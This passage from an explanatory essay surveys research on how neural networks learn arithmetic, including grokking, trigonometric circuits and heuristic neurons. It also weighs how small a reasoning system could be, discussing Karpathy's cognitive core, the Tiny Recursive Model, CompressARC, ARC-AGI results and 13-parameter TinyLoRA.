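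To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five clocks made its predictions much worse, while removing everything except the five clocks reduced its loss by 70%. The network has over 200,000 parameters, but a formula with five terms accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores.

The improvement was also less sudden than it looked. The trigonometric method developed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, but accuracy on new sums was still poor because, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), the memorised answers were interfering with the method. *Weight decay*, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks the weights, then removed those answers over the next few thousand passes. It favours the trigonometric method because memorising takes larger weights. Without weight decay or another form of *regularisation*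 (a penalty or restriction that discourages overfitting), the networks didn't grok.

This was a tiny network with a single task, and every test sum used numbers it had seen in training. But *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a very different kind of network, an image generator, to do modular addition with pictures of numbers. The generator also grokked, and it used the same trigonometric identities.

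### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic as a very small part of predicting text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four of these models and found that they used something much messier than a single general rule. They gave the models problems such as 226 − 68, replaced the activity of individual neurons with their activity from a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to solve the problems correctly.

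Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to inputs in a certain range, to even numbers or to certain digits. None of these rules can produce the right answer alone, but a combination can. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour answers between 150 and 180, another answers between 130 and 165, and a third answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, fits all three.

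Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*. They matched 91% of the important neurons to patterns they had defined. Switching off the neurons for one pattern reduced average accuracy on sums with that pattern from about 95% to 66%. When the model made a mistake, it usually had plenty of relevant rules, but together they didn't favour the right answer strongly enough.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found something closer to a single algorithm in similar models. The models represent a number by its size and by its positions on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. To add 37 and 45, a model can combine 7 and 5 on the circle of 10 to get 2, and 37 and 45 on the circle of 100 to get 82. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they accept that models may also use other methods. GPT-J, the model they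 studied most closely, gets 80.5% of sums with numbers below 100 right, so if it uses this algorithm, it does so imperfectly.

The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds to even numbers is responding to a number's position on the circle of two, and one that responds to a particular last digit is responding to its position on the circle of ten. According to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), researchers still have no unified explanation of how language models do arithmetic.

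All of these models are now old, but newer work on the heuristics still uses the Llama 3 family. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three models from that family the same sums as symbols, word problems and Python code. Many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats, so the partial rules at least generalise across different ways of writing a sum.

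Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. They conclude that the errors come from the wrong activity in shared neurons rather than from separate neurons for each format. But activity from a successful attempt may already contain the answer, so the correction is weaker evidence about what caused the errors.

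### What decides the outcome

Regularisation matters, since Nanda's networks didn't grok without it. But it isn't enough, because Vafa and colleagues' model didn't find the law even with weight decay, although they used a weaker setting.

Longer training helped with modular addition, but it doesn't always replace partial rules with a general one. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia, a language model whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Between 23,000 and 143,000 training steps, the model gradually settled on its final set of heuristics. They found no sign that another method was replacing these heuristics.

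More data can also help. Nanda's networks generalised without delay when they were trained on enough sums. But more orbits of the same kind would have done little to steer the transformer towards forces rather than ellipses, because both descriptions fit those orbits. Orbits in which the planets pull strongly on one another would be more useful, because a fixed ellipse would predict them wrongly.

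The design of the network and the format of its data can matter just as much. Liu and colleagues changed which description their network favoured by changing only how many positions it could use. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that treat a number like 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to use the column method children learn. They warn that their results may not apply to models that process numbers one digit at a time.

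Whether a network finds the law may depend mostly on whether it can do well in training without it. An ellipse is enough to predict the path of a planet pulled only by its sun, and approximate rules get most short sums right. In modular addition, weight decay penalised large weights, and the trigonometric method got every training sum right with smaller weights than memorising needed.

### Are many local rules a failure?

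Short, exact rules exist for orbits and arithmetic, and the networks that relied on local rules instead made mistakes that the exact ones would have avoided. In other subjects, such as the irregular verbs of English, many local rules may be the best description available. Nikankin and colleagues note that heuristics can be enough to reliably predict legal moves in a board game.

Finding many partial rules inside a network isn't good evidence that the task it learned is complicated. Llama 3 uses thousands of neurons for addition, even though the method fits on a page of a schoolbook. Minsky's argument from the variety of the brain's regions has a similar weakness, because many different regions could also produce something with a short description.

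These arithmetic studies also tested only answers that a model gives immediately, in a single token. People answer 7 × 8 from memory and habit but work out 4,718 × 962 on paper. A language model can also write out its working or run a program, and then its partial rules only have to be reliable for one small step at a time.

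## How small can a capable system be?

A language model doesn't have to store every fact in its weights, because it could look facts up. If most of a large model's weights hold facts, a much smaller model might reason just as well, and the ability to reason might have a fairly short description.

### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, who wrote microgpt, argues for this in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks training on internet text both fills a model with knowledge and builds small circuits for tasks such as noticing a pattern in a prompt and continuing it. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the *cognitive core*. He suspects the knowledge even does some harm, because models rely on it when a problem is unlike anything on the internet.

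Karpathy predicts that a good core could have about a billion parameters, compared with roughly a trillion in the best models at the time. It would detect gaps in its knowledge and look up what was missing. He blames the size of these models on their training data. A random page from that data is more likely to be stock symbols or spam than a newspaper article, so the models use most of their capacity for "memory work instead of cognitive work". A strong model could pick out the useful text and then teach a small one.

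Patel asked why the core would need even a billion parameters. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, does better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Karpathy had no calculation behind his figure and said only that doing something interesting should take "at least a billion knobs". He also wants the core to keep some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look everything up couldn't reason internally.

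Patel also suggested why looking things up might work well. The weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 hold about 0.07 bits per token of training text. The model keeps about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token of its prompt, which is 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the prompt to having the chapter open.

### Can reasoning do without the facts?

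Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, doubts that anyone can cleanly separate reasoning from knowledge. People learn a technique from particular examples and only later apply it more generally. In a language model, the skill may depend on the examples, so that removing them removes the skill too.

People can forget the examples they learned from and still keep the skill. Most adults can do long division without remembering any of the sums they did at school. But Goedecke's worry looks reasonable for language models that add with a bag of heuristics, since they may have no separate procedure for addition that would remain if those heuristics were removed.

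His second objection is that good reasoning may need broad abstractions that don't fit in a small model. He cites Anthropic research in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet". This objection is weaker, because small models keep improving. Goedecke himself notes that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad exam, and that a Gemma model 58 times smaller now scores about 65%.

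MMLU tests both reasoning and general knowledge, so these scores don't show how much each depends on model size. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same text, then compare their scores on questions that require remembered facts with their scores on questions that supply every fact needed. If Karpathy is right, scores on the second kind should stop improving at a much smaller model size.

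A core would also need to know a language, or it couldn't use what it looked up. That alone doesn't rule out a core with a billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 2,000 megabytes, and Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that a person's knowledge of their own language takes up only about one megabyte.

### Puzzles that need few facts

ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests reasoning and requires very little factual knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, apply it to a new grid, and get every square right within two attempts. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the puzzles assume only ideas that children usually have by age four, such as objects and counting.

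Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody should be able to prepare for a particular one. Two people who tried the private puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, solved 97% and 98% of them. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is harder for machines, but at least two untrained people solved each of its puzzles.

### The Tiny Recursive Model

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, presented a network for such puzzles with only 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It makes up for its size by running the same two layers many times. It works with the puzzle, x, its current answer, y, and a block of numbers, z, that serves as scratch paper:

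1. The network takes x, y and z and produces a new z. It does this six times.
2. The same network takes y and z, without the puzzle, and produces a new y.
3. The program repeats steps 1 and 2 twice more, which completes a round.
4. During training, the program compares y with the correct answer and adjusts the weights.
5. The next round starts from the latest y and z. There are up to 16 rounds in training and always 16 in testing.

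The network has only two layers, but each round uses it 21 times, so 16 rounds pass the puzzle through the equivalent of 672 layers.

A version with 5 million parameters, trained on 1,000 hard Sudoku puzzles, solved 87.4% of about 423,000 new ones. Using four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, reduced this to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that the larger network overfitted the small training set, but has no theory of why repetition helps so much.

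On the public ARC puzzles, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, scored 15.8% and 1.3%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.0% and 4.9%. A system built on xAI's Grok 4 scored much higher than all three, at 79.6% and 29.4%.

TRM is also far narrower than a language model. Each kind of puzzle needs its own trained network, and the design that did best on Sudoku solved no mazes, even when trained on them.

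### Identifiers and voting

Each of a puzzle's example pairs is a separate training case for TRM, with an identifier for the puzzle. The training data include the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers. Training also gives each identifier a list of 512 numbers. At test time, the network receives the new grid and the identifier, without the example pairs.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a public copy of TRM that scored 40% on the 400 evaluation puzzles. When they replaced the puzzle identifiers with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero. This makes sense if the identifier is the network's only information about which rule to apply. They suggest that the identifier's numbers may act as a key to a small program for that puzzle, but they didn't look inside the network to check.

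The figure of 7 million parameters excludes the identifiers. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM on 960 puzzles and about 1,000 variations of each, made by recolouring, rotating, flipping or shifting the grids. Every variation had its own identifier of 512 numbers, which makes roughly 490 million numbers in total, about 70 times as many as the network has. The identifiers could probably be described much more briefly, since variations of one puzzle share a rule, but the network depends on the information they hold.

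TRM also attempts 1,000 variations of each test puzzle and gives the most common answer. Roye-Azar and colleagues found that its score dropped from 40% to 29.25% with a single attempt. At 32 milliseconds each, 1,000 consecutive attempts take about half a minute. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, would need over an hour for the same number, and it scored only about 2% after simple fine-tuning on the same kind of puzzle. TRM's design therefore suits these puzzles well even with a single attempt.

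The repeated steps raised the public copy's score only slightly, from 38.25% after the first step to 40.5% at the end. Repetition may still help during training. In an earlier analysis of TRM's predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the ARC Prize Foundation found that training over several rounds raised accuracy from 19% to 39%.

### A simpler loop

In November 2026, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's separate answer and scratch paper with one block of numbers, s. Leaving out a step that rescales s, the update is

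s ← (1 − a)·s + a·f(s + x)

where f is the network and a sets how quickly each part of s changes. Where a is 1, the new output replaces the old value completely. Where a is 1/49, about 98% of the old value remains. The program reads the answer only from the slower half of s, so a passing idea has to persist for several steps before it affects the answer.

The new model has as many parameters as TRM. At the end of training, it solved 91.2% of unseen Sudoku puzzles, while a TRM that the team trained solved 77.3%, down from a peak of 88.3%. Without the gradual updates, the new model solved over 99% of the training puzzles but only 55% of unseen ones. The gradual updates therefore seem to prevent memorisation, much as weight decay did in modular addition.

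The model scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 score is not a real improvement on TRM's 7.8%, because the difference is less than one puzzle out of 120.

More computation can still make up for a small network on some tasks. When Glass and colleagues ran the trained Sudoku model for 64 rounds instead of 16, its accuracy rose to 96.7%. They also found an error in TRM's maze data. When the original program rotated or flipped a maze, the recorded path could break the rule for choosing between equally short routes. Trained on corrected paths, TRM solved 94.5% of new mazes at its best, compared with the published 85.3%, so the data error probably explains part of what had looked like a limit of a small network.

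### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, used no training data except the puzzle itself. For each puzzle, their program, CompressARC, starts with a randomly initialised network of 76,000 parameters and looks for a short description of the grids.

The network turns a block of random numbers, z, into a full set of grids, including the missing answer. Training minimises

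KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy

The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to specify how z differs from pure noise. The second is the number needed to correct the network's errors on the known grids. The missing grid adds no correction bits, however the network fills it in. Following Occam's razor, Liao and Gu bet that whatever gives the shortest description of the known grids will also fill in the missing one correctly.

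In one puzzle, pale blue lines divide a grid into boxes, and each box's colour depends on which side of the grid it is on. After 50 training steps, CompressARC had copied the lines into its answer. After 200 it had filled the spaces between them with patches of colour, and after 350 it had matched most colours to the right sides. At the end, four of the 18 parts of z held nearly all its information. They recorded where the lines were and which colour went with which direction, which is close to how a person would describe the rule.

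CompressARC solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes for each, and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. A standard image network trained only on the example pairs of each puzzle solved 0.75% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

Most of this difference probably comes from the network's design. Liao and Gu built it to treat all colours and orientations alike, and gave it operations such as shifting a pattern by one square. They used the public training puzzles to help choose these features, so CompressARC benefits from knowledge about ARC even though it never trains on those puzzles.

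CompressARC minimises a quantity that leaves out the network's weights, so that quantity isn't the full length of a program for the puzzle. At 16 bits each, the 76,000 weights take about 1.2 million bits, while eight grids of the largest size take only about 24,000. CompressARC is good evidence that a search for short descriptions can find general rules, but those descriptions are short only if the network isn't counted.

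### Large models on the same puzzles

TRM's lead over famous language models didn't last. By July 2026, large general models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best of these tiny networks, tested on the public puzzles, were still below 10%. The tiny networks therefore don't show that a few million parameters are enough for this kind of reasoning.

The large models' scores don't prove that a huge store of knowledge is necessary either, because some of their success comes from computation. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same puzzle. On ARC-AGI-2, a program that made Gemini 3 Pro check and revise its answers raised its score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

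Familiarity with the test may have helped too. Chollet and colleagues noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's standard colour names, although its instructions contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. They conclude that ARC data were well represented in its training, but can't say how much this raised its score.

Chollet and colleagues also think that AI reasoning in general depends on how well a model's training covers the subject, and that making it independent of that coverage will take new ideas. This supports Goedecke's doubts about current models, but it doesn't rule out Karpathy's core, which he expects to need much better training data.

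### Thirteen numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved a Qwen2.5 language model by training just 13 numbers (26 bytes), the smallest figure in this debate. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.

The model itself has 7.6 billion weights, which stay fixed in large tables. The method, TinyLoRA, adds a small change to each table W:

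W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the table's two strongest patterns, and each P recombines them in a fixed, randomly chosen way. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many tables share, so changing one of them changes weights throughout the model.

Reinforcement learning worked much better than imitation with so few numbers. A model that learned from worked solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues think this is because a mark of right or wrong contains at most one bit of information, all of it relevant, while a worked solution also contains wording and other details that the model is trained to copy.

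The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The gain was clearer on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, where training 13 numbers raised the score from 3.3% to 16.0%. Training all 7.6 billion weights raised it to 20.0%.

These 13 numbers encode only an adjustment to Qwen2.5. Someone who already has Qwen2.5 needs only 26 bytes and the method to reproduce the improved model, but anyone else also needs about 15 gigabytes of weights. Similarly, telling a student to "show your working" may raise their exam marks, but those three words don't describe how the student does maths. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may already have been in the model, and that training may only have had to change its style, such as by making its answers longer.

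Two other results fit this explanation. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get most of the possible improvement, which would be strange if those numbers contained the ability to reason. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen's original training included similar problems. The extra training can't have taught the model much mathematics, since 26 bytes can't hold much, but the experiment doesn't show how many of the 7.6 billion weights the model needs for reasoning.

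### What each figure counts

| System | Size people quote | What the figure leaves out | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights | The hand-designed structure and 20 minutes of training per puzzle | ARC puzzles |
| TRM | 7 million weights | The identifiers, the training puzzles and 1,000 attempts per answer | One kind of puzzle per network |
| TinyLoRA | 13 numbers | 7.6 billion weights and the text they came from | Maths problems |
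| Cognitive core (conjecture) | 1 billion weights | The sources it searches and the larger model that teaches it | General reasoning |

Only some of these omissions affect the length of a compact description. TRM's identifiers and Qwen's weights make it longer, unless the code and training data together give a shorter description, as they did for microgpt. TRM's 1,000 attempts and CompressARC's 20 minutes add nothing to the length, just as AlphaZero's computation didn't.

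Scope is the hardest factor to allow for. A pocket calculator is tiny and multiplies better than any person, but its size is a poor guide to how large a general reasoning system must be. TRM and CompressARC have a wider range than a calculator, but neither can read a question or decide what to look up, and Karpathy's core would have to do both.
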